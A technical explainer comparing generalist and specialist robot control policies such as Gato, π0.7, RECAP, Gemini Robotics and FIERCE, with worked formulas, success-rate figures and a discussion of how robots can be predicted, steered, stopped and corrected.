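# Generalist sequence models for control: can one model replace many specialised agents, and can it be steered?

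## Generalist and specialist policies, and what controllability means

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, picks its next action from what it has observed. In current work the rule is usually a neural network. A specialist policy is a network trained or fine-tuned for one task or a narrow family of tasks, such as folding shirts. A generalist policy is one network, with one set of weights, that performs many tasks, sometimes on several embodiments (bodies with their own sensors and controls). Many recent generalists are sequence models, which predict the next element of a sequence, called a token, from the tokens before it. They are usually transformers, like the networks behind chatbots. For a robot, the tokens are pieces of text, patches of camera image, sensor readings and parts of motor commands.

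Developers hope that one such network can replace many separately trained ones. Whether it can is a separate question from how well people can direct and stop it once it is running, and both answers depend heavily on what "replace" and "direct" mean.

### A robot that clears a table

In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) tested a real robot on clearing a table after a meal. The task is to put dishes and cutlery into a bin for washing and rubbish into the trash. The robot was also given requests such as clearing the trash but leaving the dishes.

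At each step the robot takes an observation, made up of its camera images and the positions of its joints and gripper. The policy combines the observation with the instruction and outputs an action, which is a command to the joints and gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the table is clear or time runs out. One such run is an episode. Everything the robot has observed and done so far in the episode is its history, which matters because the latest image may not show a fork that a napkin now covers.

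The newsletter Understanding AI describes this loop in RT-2, the 2023 Google system that gave vision-language-action models (VLAs) their name. A VLA is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text. RT-2 received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, and it output a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, rotation and opening. A simple task could take dozens of rounds. Even the smallest version produced only about five actions a second, while smooth motion needs about fifty. Newer policies therefore predict an action chunk, a run of up to 50 future actions, at once. At 50 commands a second, a full chunk fixes one second of motion, though developers often have the robot execute only the first part before the policy receives a new image.

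To compare episodes, researchers assign each step a number called a reward, then add up the rewards over the episode to get the return. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a simple scheme that gives minus one for every step, nothing extra for success at the end, and a large penalty for failure. Under this scheme, clearing a table in 400 steps gets a return of −400, clearing it in 900 steps gets −900, and a failed episode gets far less than a successful one of the same length.

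### How a policy learns

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of a demonstrator, usually a person who operates the arm remotely. It needs no reward and no risky experiments. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes its weaknesses. The demonstrations must cover a wide enough range of situations. Small errors also compound. If the arm nudges a cup to a place where no demonstrator ever left one, the next prediction is worse, which leads to further errors. Finally, nothing in the method trains the policy to outperform the demonstrator.

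Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and reward. The robot attempts the task, the episode earns a return, and training makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. The policy can in principle do the task better than a human demonstrator, because the reward depends on the outcome and not on how closely the robot copies a person's movements. But the robot has to practise. Real attempts take time and break plates, and a simulator never quite matches the real table. RL combines well with learning from demonstrations, and Amin and colleagues train their policy on demonstrations first and then on its own attempts.

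Most of the models at issue share one training objective, whatever their architecture:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,c_t,\,a_t)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c_t)\big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights and 𝒟 the dataset of recorded episodes. At moment t in an episode, h_t is the history so far and a_t is the recorded action or action chunk. The conditioning c_t is extra input that should select the behaviour, such as an instruction, an image of the goal or, in some models, the return the operator wants. The expression π_θ(a_t | h_t, c_t) is the probability the network assigns to the recorded action given that history and conditioning, and 𝔼 denotes the average over the dataset. Training seeks the weights that make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

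The logarithm heavily penalises assigning a very low probability to what the demonstrator did. If the network gave the demonstrator's actual grasp a probability of 0.5, that moment contributes about −0.7 to the average, but at a probability of 0.01 it contributes about −4.6. For continuous motion, developers optimise only an approximation of this formula. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Physical Intelligence, generates action chunks by flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into a smooth movement. The paper notes that flow matching optimises an approximate lower bound on the log-probability.

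If half the demonstrators lift a plate by its left edge and half by its right, the best policy under the training objective assigns half the probability to each. A network too crude to represent both options may aim for the middle and grasp neither edge. Conditioning can distinguish the two options, but using it lowers the training loss only where it helps predict the recorded action. If every recorded episode ends with an empty table regardless of the instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss.

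### Three claims inside "one model replaces many"

The strictest claim is that the generalist matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. A fair test uses the same robot, objects and scoring for both, and the claim is refuted if a specialist stays clearly ahead on even one task. Ai and colleagues make a more limited claim, covering several tasks. They report that π0.7 operates an espresso machine and does other dexterous jobs about as well as models trained with RL specifically for those jobs. However, the training data for π0.7 included recordings from RL-trained agents. Training one model on the behaviour of another is called distillation, and a generalist that reaches the specialists' level this way can replace them only after they have been built.

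A weaker claim is that starting from a generalist reduces the training each specialist needs. Amin and colleagues take a policy trained on many tasks and many robots, then fine-tune it separately for laundry, espresso and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, their full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This approach still needs a separate policy for each task, but none has to be trained from scratch. Their comparisons show that extra training on one task improves performance, but not how much training the general starting point saved, because every baseline also began from a pretrained model.

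Some tasks have no specialist. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 load a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it step by step in words, and had it fold laundry on a robot for which the training data contained no folding. A success rate that would be poor for a specialist can still be useful if the alternative is a robot that cannot do the job. So a generalist that succeeds four times in five across a thousand household tasks could fall short of the strict claim on almost all of them and still be the better purchase.

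Researchers use the word "specialist" in different ways. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, applies it to all VLAs because they learn robot control from demonstrations, and keeps "generalist" for general AI models such as Claude Opus 5.5. By the definitions above, a VLA that performs many tasks with one set of weights is a generalist policy, and Apple's is a different arrangement in which a general reasoning model commands the robot.

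### Three parts of controllability

The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats controllability as control by a person or another external agent, and gives uncertainty about how AI systems will behave as a reason for wanting it. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, lists five properties: a clear ranking of control signals, interruptibility, enforcement while the system runs, persistence of control over long interactions, and a log that people can audit. Neither includes predictability in controllability, but for a robot it should be included. If a robot drops a glass, the glass falls in under half a second, and a person who did not expect this will not reach the stop button in time.

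Predictability is how well we can forecast a policy's behaviour in deployment from tests run beforehand. Steerability is how reliably changing the conditioning changes the behaviour as intended. The third part of controllability is the ability to stop and correct the policy. The table-clearing robot can have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose the robot clears every object from the table whatever anyone asks, and never stops early. We could predict its behaviour almost perfectly from tests, but a diner who asked it to take only the trash would lose the dishes as well, and objecting halfway through would change nothing. Shi and colleagues found something close to this in a "flat" policy, a single network that turns the request directly into motion. It often cleared everything regardless of the request, and it did not react to feedback during the task. The same underlying policy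 carried out simple commands almost without error when an expert gave them one at a time, so poor motor skill did not explain the failures. The training data did not fully explain them either, since a flat policy trained on a wider range of artificial requests still tended to clear everything.

A robot can also look competent without following its instruction. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model that predicts how a scene will change can likewise produce a smooth, realistic result that disregards the command it was given. This can be tested by changing only the instruction, with the same starting scene, and checking whether the behaviour changes as intended. *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for humanoid robots, treating steerability as a requirement in addition to movement quality.

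A robot that passes that comparison can clear only the trash or only the dishes, whichever the diner wants. It may still occasionally drop a glass for reasons that testing didn't reveal, and do so more often in evening light. It may also accept new instructions only at certain moments. *Tripwire* (2026) describes this limit in systems where a language-model agent commands a robot in turns. The agent typically regains control only after its command has finished, so it can steer the robot between commands but not during one.

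The last case is a robot that has a poor policy but is easy to stop. It reaches for the wrong things unpredictably, and instructions have no visible effect, but an operator can press a stop button to halt it at once, take over the arm by remote control and put the plate back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility for AI agents as a separate principle from general human oversight. Engineers can automate some of the stopping with a safety filter, a separate component that changes or blocks actions that would break a stated limit, such as a maximum speed near a person's hand.

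Correcting a policy is harder than stopping it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) counts stop-and-resume as the simplest kind of intervention. If an operator stops a robot arm as it reaches for a bowl that should stay, then lets it resume, the policy receives the same input and may well reach for the bowl again. To prevent this, something in the policy's inputs or weights has to change. In the layered system that Shi and colleagues built, a remark such as "that's not trash" immediately triggers a second model, which issues a new command to the one that moves the arm, and the robot puts the bowl back down. This corrects the current episode but not the policy itself. To improve the policy, Amin and colleagues add operators' takeovers to the training data, though they warn that a takeover is disruptive and that even experts do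 not intervene with consistent quality.

### Measuring performance

The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a written criterion, so it depends heavily on how that criterion is worded. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tests, clearing waste from a coffee table counts as complete only when every designated item lies in its correct bin and the robot has let go of it. Many criteria include a time limit, such as the 200 seconds that Amin and colleagues allow for a double espresso. A success rate based on few trials is also imprecise. For example, nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 66% at the usual 95% confidence level.

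Games and simulations score in points of very different sizes, so researchers rescale them. The expert-normalised score, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, used for DeepMind's early generalist Gato, puts a policy that acts at random at 0% and the task's own expert at 100%:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}$$

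If random motion clears one item from the table, the expert clears nine and the generalist clears seven, the generalist scores 75%, because it clears six of the eight items that separate the expert from random motion. A weaker expert makes a high score easier to reach, and an average over hundreds of tasks can hide a few on which the policy is useless.

Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it depends on speed as well as reliability. Systems with the same success rate can have very different throughput. In the Apple experiments, two robot-trained policies and the general AI model each succeeded in putting a cube and a banana in a bowl in nine trials out of nine, but their average times were 26, 30 and 182 seconds. Excluding the time to reset the scene, that is about 138, 120 and 20 completions an hour.

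There are three competing views on how to build such systems: train one model on every task, keep specialists, or let a general reasoning model command the robot. They differ on six questions: (1) Does training on many tasks help each one (transfer) or hurt it (interference)? (2) Do generalists match specialists in direct comparison? (3) Does asking a sequence model for a good outcome produce one? (4) How well do instructions, goal images and quality labels steer a generalist? (5) Can anyone predict its behaviour and catch its failures in time? (6) Is one shared policy easier or harder to contain, correct and certify than many separate ones?

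## The case for one model trained on every task

The argument for a single model starts with the scarcity of robot data. A company that wants a shirt-folding policy has to pay people to fold shirts by remote control, and if every task has its own network, those recordings don't help train a policy for making espresso. A single network trained on all the recordings can use what it learns about gripping and reaching in one task to perform the others. Reed and colleagues made a similar argument for Gato in 2022. A sequence model can train on any data that fits into a sequence, so its training set can be larger and more varied, and nobody has to design a new network for each kind of problem.

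Reed and colleagues also expected such a model to keep improving as it grew, because language models had improved steadily with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They added the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which make good use of computing power have tended to overtake specialised ones, but qualified it with the word "eventually". Neither point is direct evidence about robots, which have no supply of data comparable to the text on the web.

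Language also matters in this view because all robots can share it. A two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered humanoid hand need quite different motor commands to open a drawer, but both can be given the instruction "open the drawer". Reed and colleagues hoped that a shared language would let a model combine known skills into new behaviour. Ai and colleagues have the same hope for π0.7, by analogy with language models, which can combine facts and formats in ways not found in their training data. They acknowledge that earlier VLAs could not do this, and that many needed fine-tuning to perform even their training tasks fluently.

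Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also has a commercial reason to favour a single model. It writes software for robots built by other firms, including Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, wants an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. One set of weights for all those robots would mean one system to train, test and update. On the product page *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind contrasts its approach with robots that repeat a single task, and says its model can complete tasks it has never trained on.

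These reasons can hold independently. A single set of weights is easier to maintain even if training on one task doesn't improve performance on the others, and pooled data can still be useful when every customer gets a separately fine-tuned copy.

### Gato turned everything into a sequence

A transformer takes in a sequence, so Gato's designers had to convert data from video games, robot arms and text into sequences of the same kind. For text, they used a standard tool that splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999. A button press in an Atari game is already a whole number, and Gato used it unchanged, in the range 0 to 1,023. The same number can therefore represent a piece of text or a button press, and the network has to use context to distinguish them.

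Joint angles and torques (turning forces) vary continuously, so Reed and colleagues divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, numbered 32,000 to 33,023. A torque of 0.3 becomes token 32,665, and converting the token back recovers the torque to within about 0.001.

Some sensor readings lie far outside that range. These first go through the mu-law, a formula from telephone engineering that compresses large values more than small ones:

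$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(\mu|x| + 1)}{\ln(\mu M + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\; M = 256$$

Here sgn(x) is the sign of the reading x, M is the size of reading that maps to 1, and μ sets the strength of the compression. Readings of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 map to about 0.24, 0.45, 0.68 and 0.91. A bin covers about 0.02 near a reading of 1 and about 2 near a reading of 100, which is 2% of the reading in both cases. A linear scale from −256 to 256 would make every bin half a unit wide, which is far too coarse for a joint angle.

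Images enter the model as patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A small image network converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that takes up one place in the sequence, without first assigning the patch a token number.

Camera images therefore take up much of the sequence. The arm in Gato's block-stacking tests had two cameras of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image yields 64 patches, so the two cameras use 128 tokens per step, before counting joint readings or actions. Gato's context, the stretch of sequence it could process at once, held 1,024 tokens, or fewer than eight steps. At the arm's 20 steps a second, that is less than 0.4 seconds. Reed and colleagues count about 24.4 billion tokens in 387,000 simulated stacking episodes of 400 steps each, or roughly 158 per step. At that rate, the context holds about six and a half steps, or a third of a second. To reach further back, they gave Gato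 a memory of the network's internal results from earlier in the sequence when it ran, but they did not train it with that memory.

Training then works as it does for a language model, with one change:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

This is the loss for one training sequence, where x_i is the token at position i and x_{<i} is all the tokens before it. The mask m_i is 1 if the token is text or part of an action, and 0 if it is an observation such as an image patch or a joint reading. Gato therefore takes observations as input but isn't trained to predict them. For the action tokens, this is behaviour cloning, where the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an action has five tokens and the network gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole action has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

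The network's input also has to identify the task, because tasks in the same environment can share the same robot and controls. Reed and colleagues did this with an example of the task instead of a label. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with a stretch of another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half of those stretches came from the end of the episode, which often shows the goal reached. In tests, the researchers prompted Gato with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

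The first observation follows the demonstration in the sequence. Gato then samples an action one token at a time, software converts the tokens back into torques or button presses, the environment advances one step, and the new observation joins the sequence. The stacking arm needed five numbers per action (four for motion and one for the gripper), so the network had to run five times within each twentieth of a second. This limited the model's size, and Reed and colleagues chose 1.2 billion parameters because a model of about that size could still control a real robot in real time.

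### What Gato achieved in 2022

Using one set of weights, Gato scored above 50% on the expert-normalised scale in more than 450 of its 604 tasks, or about three quarters. Eight of the 604 appear to be text and image datasets rather than control tasks, but excluding them barely changes the share. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. On a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in about half of its attempts, a rate similar to that of a baseline trained only for stacking.

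Half the expert's score is a low threshold. On 45 simulated arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, Gato passed it on 44, but it passed 80% of the expert's score on 35 and 90% on only three. In Atari, Gato did worse than both the single-game RL agents that had supplied its training data and a version of Gato trained only on Atari.

Gato also depended on specialist agents. Reed and colleagues took their simulated control data from RL agents trained separately for the various environments, and found that keeping only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return worked well. Gato therefore showed that one fairly small network can hold hundreds of skills, with some loss of quality, once other networks have learned them.

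### How π0.7 produces a movement

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from 2026, keeps Gato's idea of one network for many tasks and robots but changes most of the design. Gato learned language, images and control together in a single training run. π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, which has already learned from text and images what a fridge or an air fryer looks like. Gemma 3 serves as the backbone, and a smaller transformer with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, takes the backbone's internal activity as input and produces the motion. The whole model has about 5 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as Gato.

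They also deal with the short memory by using a video encoder to compress past camera frames into a fixed number of tokens, so a longer history doesn't take room from other inputs.

Ai and colleagues use more varied training data than Gato's. It includes human demonstrations, autonomous attempts by earlier models (including RL-trained agents), failures, first-person videos of people doing chores, and images and text from the web. They keep the kind of weak episodes that Reed and colleagues discarded, and add labels for speed, quality and mistakes so that the model can distinguish good work from bad. They argue that without these labels, a model trained on this mixture would average different strategies together and do none of them well. If the labels work as intended, they greatly increase the supply of usable data, because every recorded attempt by a robot can be used for training, whether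 or not it succeeds.

The biggest change is in how the model generates actions. For a two-armed robot with 14 joint and gripper values, a 50-step action chunk covering one second of motion contains 700 numbers. With Gato's method, the network would have to run 700 times in a row to produce them. The action expert in π0.7 works on all 700 together, using flow matching.

Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers into a movement. Each training example starts with a recorded chunk, a, and a chunk of pure noise of the same size, ε. The training program mixes the two:

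$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau\, a$$

At τ = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The straight line from the noise to the movement has the direction a − ε. The network sees only the mixture, the value of τ, the history h and the conditioning c, and has to guess that direction:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, h, c) - (a - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

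The model's prediction is v_θ, and training reduces its average squared error. Suppose the recorded position of one joint is 1 and the noise value is 0.4. Halfway from the noise to the recorded position, the mixture is 0.7, and the correct direction is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Following that direction for the remaining half adds 0.3, which brings the value to 1.

To move the robot, the computer draws a chunk of fresh noise, and the action expert predicts a direction. The computer shifts the whole chunk a short way in that direction, and the expert predicts again from the new position. After a handful of rounds, the noise has become a smooth movement. The number of rounds is the same whether the chunk has 70 numbers or 700.

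In the earlier plate example, half the demonstrators lift the plate by its left edge, at −1, and half by its right edge, at +1. In the first round the chunk is pure noise and doesn't indicate which edge the demonstrator chose, so the best guess is towards the middle. As the noise clears, a point slightly right of centre is more likely to belong to a right-edge grasp, so later guesses push it further right. The noise ends at the edge on the side where it started, so the gripper does not close on the middle of the plate.

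Ai and colleagues say they used flow matching partly for this ability to represent several good movements, and a separate, smaller action expert for speed. Representing several movements is an advantage over networks that output a single best guess, but less of one over Gato, whose bins could also give half the probability to each edge. The main gain over Gato's scheme is speed.

During training, the backbone still learns to predict actions as tokens, in a compressed code called FAST, which describes a chunk of actions by its main frequencies, much as a JPEG file describes a picture. The action expert reads from the backbone, but its errors do not change the backbone's weights. Ai and colleagues consider the token loss more stable than the action expert's loss, and use it to train the backbone, the larger of the two networks.

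A single network moves the robot in π0.7, but it is a stretch to call the complete system one model. A second network with the same architecture chooses the next subtask, such as opening the fridge door, and an image generator shows what the scene should look like shortly afterwards. The generator was built from a model with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times the size of the policy it guides. Both additions are optional, and a person can supply the subtasks instead.

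### One set of weights on several robots

Google DeepMind has made the broadest claims about different bodies. In its announcement of Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind (2025) already said that learning across robots speeds up the learning of skills. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a successor that controls an entire humanoid, including its legs, as well as two-armed robots on a stand. One checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights, drives Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid with two different kinds of hand, and also the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with simple grippers. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* takes these success rates from DeepMind's own charts:

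| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
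| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The same weights can both balance a walking humanoid and work a pair of grippers, which is an achievement. But the tasks the company showcases are among those the model does poorly. Parada's announcement cites sealing a ziplock bag as an example of the model's dexterity, and the product page cites screwing in a light bulb. The robot failed at both more often than it succeeded, though someone who saw only the videos would guess much higher success rates.

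The figures for the SharpaWave hands are also rough. All five are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, ten successes with the ziplock bag are compatible with a true success rate of about 21% to 61%, and the four weakest tasks can't be ranked reliably. The gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is far too large to be due to chance. A robot has to line up the thread before it can screw a bulb in, but not to unscrew one.

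DeepMind acknowledges some of these limitations. Parada writes that the robots still need to get faster. According to The Next Web, Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity remains a distant goal and that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

Success rates alone don't show whether sharing the weights helped. A model trained only on Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands might succeed at tying trash bags more than 44% of the time because it has nothing else to learn, or less often because it has seen less data. To find out, researchers would have to train that model on the same hand data and test it on the same bags.

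Another test of generality is whether a model can adapt to a robot it has never controlled. For this, Google DeepMind relies on a separate, smaller model that runs on the robot's own computer. Parada says it adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), compares it with its predecessor on two robots that neither had controlled before this extra training. As the hours of data per task increased, the new model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another called Dexmate. The old model reached only 6.7% on SO101 and 33.3% on Dexmate.

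These large gains support the weaker claim that a generalist makes a good starting point, but not the idea of one set of weights for every robot, since each new body gets its own training and ends up with its own version of the model. The developers also list two limits: tasks unlike those in the training data, and robots with many joints, which include those with humanoid hands.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

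In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presented the next version in November as the laboratory's most capable VLA. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, makes a broader claim of generality than before, describing a model for robots of any shape or size. However, the examples DeepMind names are again Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

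DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. It reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the kind of task, and work 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success are relative, so a 100% rise could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%. A Chinese technology report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives three individual results, which are easier to interpret. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the earlier baseline. It took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52%, up from zero.

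That last baseline does not fit the July figures, in which Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at a dustpan task 32% of the time. Either the two dustpan tests differ or the November baseline is a different model or robot, so the July and November results can't be combined into one curve of progress. Even so, a rise from zero to 93% on a task with a clear end state is hard to dismiss.

The result that drew most attention came from two working car plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. DeepMind reports a success rate of 96%. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, says the company did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. It adds that the 96% was the result of two models working together, with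 a reasoning model keeping track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

Readers can't tell how precise the 96% is without the number of trials, or what it covers without a definition of success. If it applies to each bracket, a robot filling a tray of ten would get all ten right only about two-thirds of the time. DeepMind says the robot noticed gaps in the trays and corrected them, which would raise that rate but take extra time.

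The trial is also weaker evidence for generality than it looks. Infobae reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and then moved to the factory with little loss of performance. If that training was for sorting brackets, the policy in the factory was a generalist fine-tuned into something close to a specialist. That would still be a success for general pretraining and useful to Mercedes-Benz, but another customer would need a few weeks of training for its own task.

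Size no longer restricts these models as it restricted Gato, because Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. However, sending data to the server and back causes a delay, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* notes, drawing on reporting by Ars Technica. According to the same article, Rao expects the last 4% of failures in repetitive work to be hard to remove, and Parada says that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. This is a considerable concession from the head of a team that wants one model for every robot, since a factory that only needs to sort brackets has little reason to give up accuracy for breadth.

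## The case for specialists

If a factory needs a robot only to sort brackets, a specialist policy is easier than a generalist to train for that task, to make small enough for the robot's computer, and to test on every kind of bracket the robot will handle.

Developers who train a policy on a single task can target a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which their policy often failed to fold it correctly. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up and the robot finished within 200 seconds. After two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute this result to reinforcement learning alone, without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

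A small network also reacts sooner. Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, call the size and computing demands of large VLAs major obstacles to real-time control. Their compact policy runs 12.5 times a second on one graphics card, 3.28 times as fast as OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters. Developers of large models can partly compensate for the delay. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so that each new action chunk joins smoothly onto the one the arm is already executing. But if a plug slips during the delay, the arm continues with a plan made before the slip.

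A specialist is easier to test because someone can write down what it has to do. For a double espresso, Amin and colleagues list the steps from picking up the portafilter (the handled coffee filter) to serving the cup, and count spilled coffee or a dropped portafilter as a failure. A tester needs about 370 attempts without a failure to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the true success rate is above 99%. At 200 seconds each, that takes about 20 hours. Testing a generalist to the same standard on a thousand such tasks would take more than two years of robot time, even without varying the wording of the instructions.

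Specialists don't always get such thorough tests. The policy for mixed laundry trained on 11 types of garment, but Amin and colleagues measured it on button-up shirts, one of the hardest types, which gives little evidence of how well it handles other garments, such as socks.

### Making a specialist from a generalist

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, starts from a generalist VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The researchers fine-tune this model on demonstrations of one task, and the robot then practises the task hundreds of times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a serious mistake.

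A mark for the whole attempt doesn't show which movements helped. A successful espresso may include a fumbled grasp, and a failed one may go well until the last step. So they train a second network, called a value function, to predict from the camera images and the instruction how much reward is still to come. With a reward of −1 per step, a prediction of −400 means that success is about 400 steps away. The score for a moment in the attempt, called its advantage, compares two predictions:

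$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here o_t is the observation at step t, r_k is the reward at step k, V is the value function's prediction, and N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the prediction rises from −400 to −320 over that second. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it fumbles and the prediction rises only to −380, the advantage is −30. (In practice, they rescale the predictions to lie between −1 and 0, so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

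They then turn each score into a positive or negative label. They usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the practice data is positive. For simple T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they labelled only about 10% positive. Operators' corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts make good corrections.

RECAP adds these labels to the policy's input as text and trains on every moment, although training only on the better ones would be simpler. During deployment, the robot always receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues used the same T-shirt data to compare RECAP with a method that gives weak actions less weight in training. That method reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower than RECAP's.

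The robot can then practise again with the improved policy. Each round of training restarts from the pretrained model and uses all the data collected so far for the task, because this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

Two rounds of 300 practice attempts raised throughput by 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts. Box assembly took two rounds of 960 attempts, and throughput fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Espresso took one round of 843 attempts. The finished policies made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. But people had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and step in when things went wrong, and each new task requires this work again.

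### FIERCE and the smaller specialist

A π*0.6 specialist is as large as the generalist it came from, so it reacts no faster. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) moves the task to a much smaller network. This network first learns to copy successful demonstrations, which can come from a generalist. It then practises on the real robot for 300 attempts per task, without further help from the generalist.

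During practice, a large evaluator model gives two scores. One estimates how far the task has advanced, and the other estimates the risk that the proposed action will lead to failure. Tan and colleagues explain the difference with a misaligned connector. Pushing it towards the socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to realign it looks like a setback but improves the chance of success. The reward combines both scores with the actual outcome:

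$$\tilde r_t = \eta\, d_t(2y-1) - \rho\,\ell\,\Delta t - \beta \hat f_t + \alpha\big[(1-d_t)\,\gamma^{\ell}\,\hat p_{t+\ell} - \hat p_t\big]$$

The first term is zero until the task ends, when d_t changes from 0 to 1. It then adds η for a success (y = 1) or subtracts η for a failure (y = 0). The next term penalises the time taken, which is ℓ steps of length Δt. The predicted risk of failure is f̂. The estimated progress is p̂, and the bracket rewards an increase in it since the last decision. The discount γ makes later progress count slightly less, and η, ρ, β and α set the weight of each part. Pushing the misaligned connector increases the reward through the progress term but reduces it through the risk term.

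Only the small network stays on the robot after training. Tan and colleagues compared it with π0.5, an earlier generalist from Physical Intelligence, on two real tasks. The delay in the table is the 95th-percentile time from observation to action, averaged over the two tasks. The table gives one average for both versions of π0.5.

| Policy | Peg in hole | Cup stacking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, not adapted to the task | 40% | 50% | 94 ms |
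| π0.5, fine-tuned on the task | 78% | 82% | 94 ms |
| Small network, copying only | 30% | 38% | 22 ms |
| Small network, FIERCE without the risk penalty | 82% | 88% | not given |
| Small network, full FIERCE | 91% | 93% | 22 ms |

An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels about 9 millimetres in 94 milliseconds and about 2 millimetres in 22 milliseconds, a difference that matters when it has to fit a peg into a hole.

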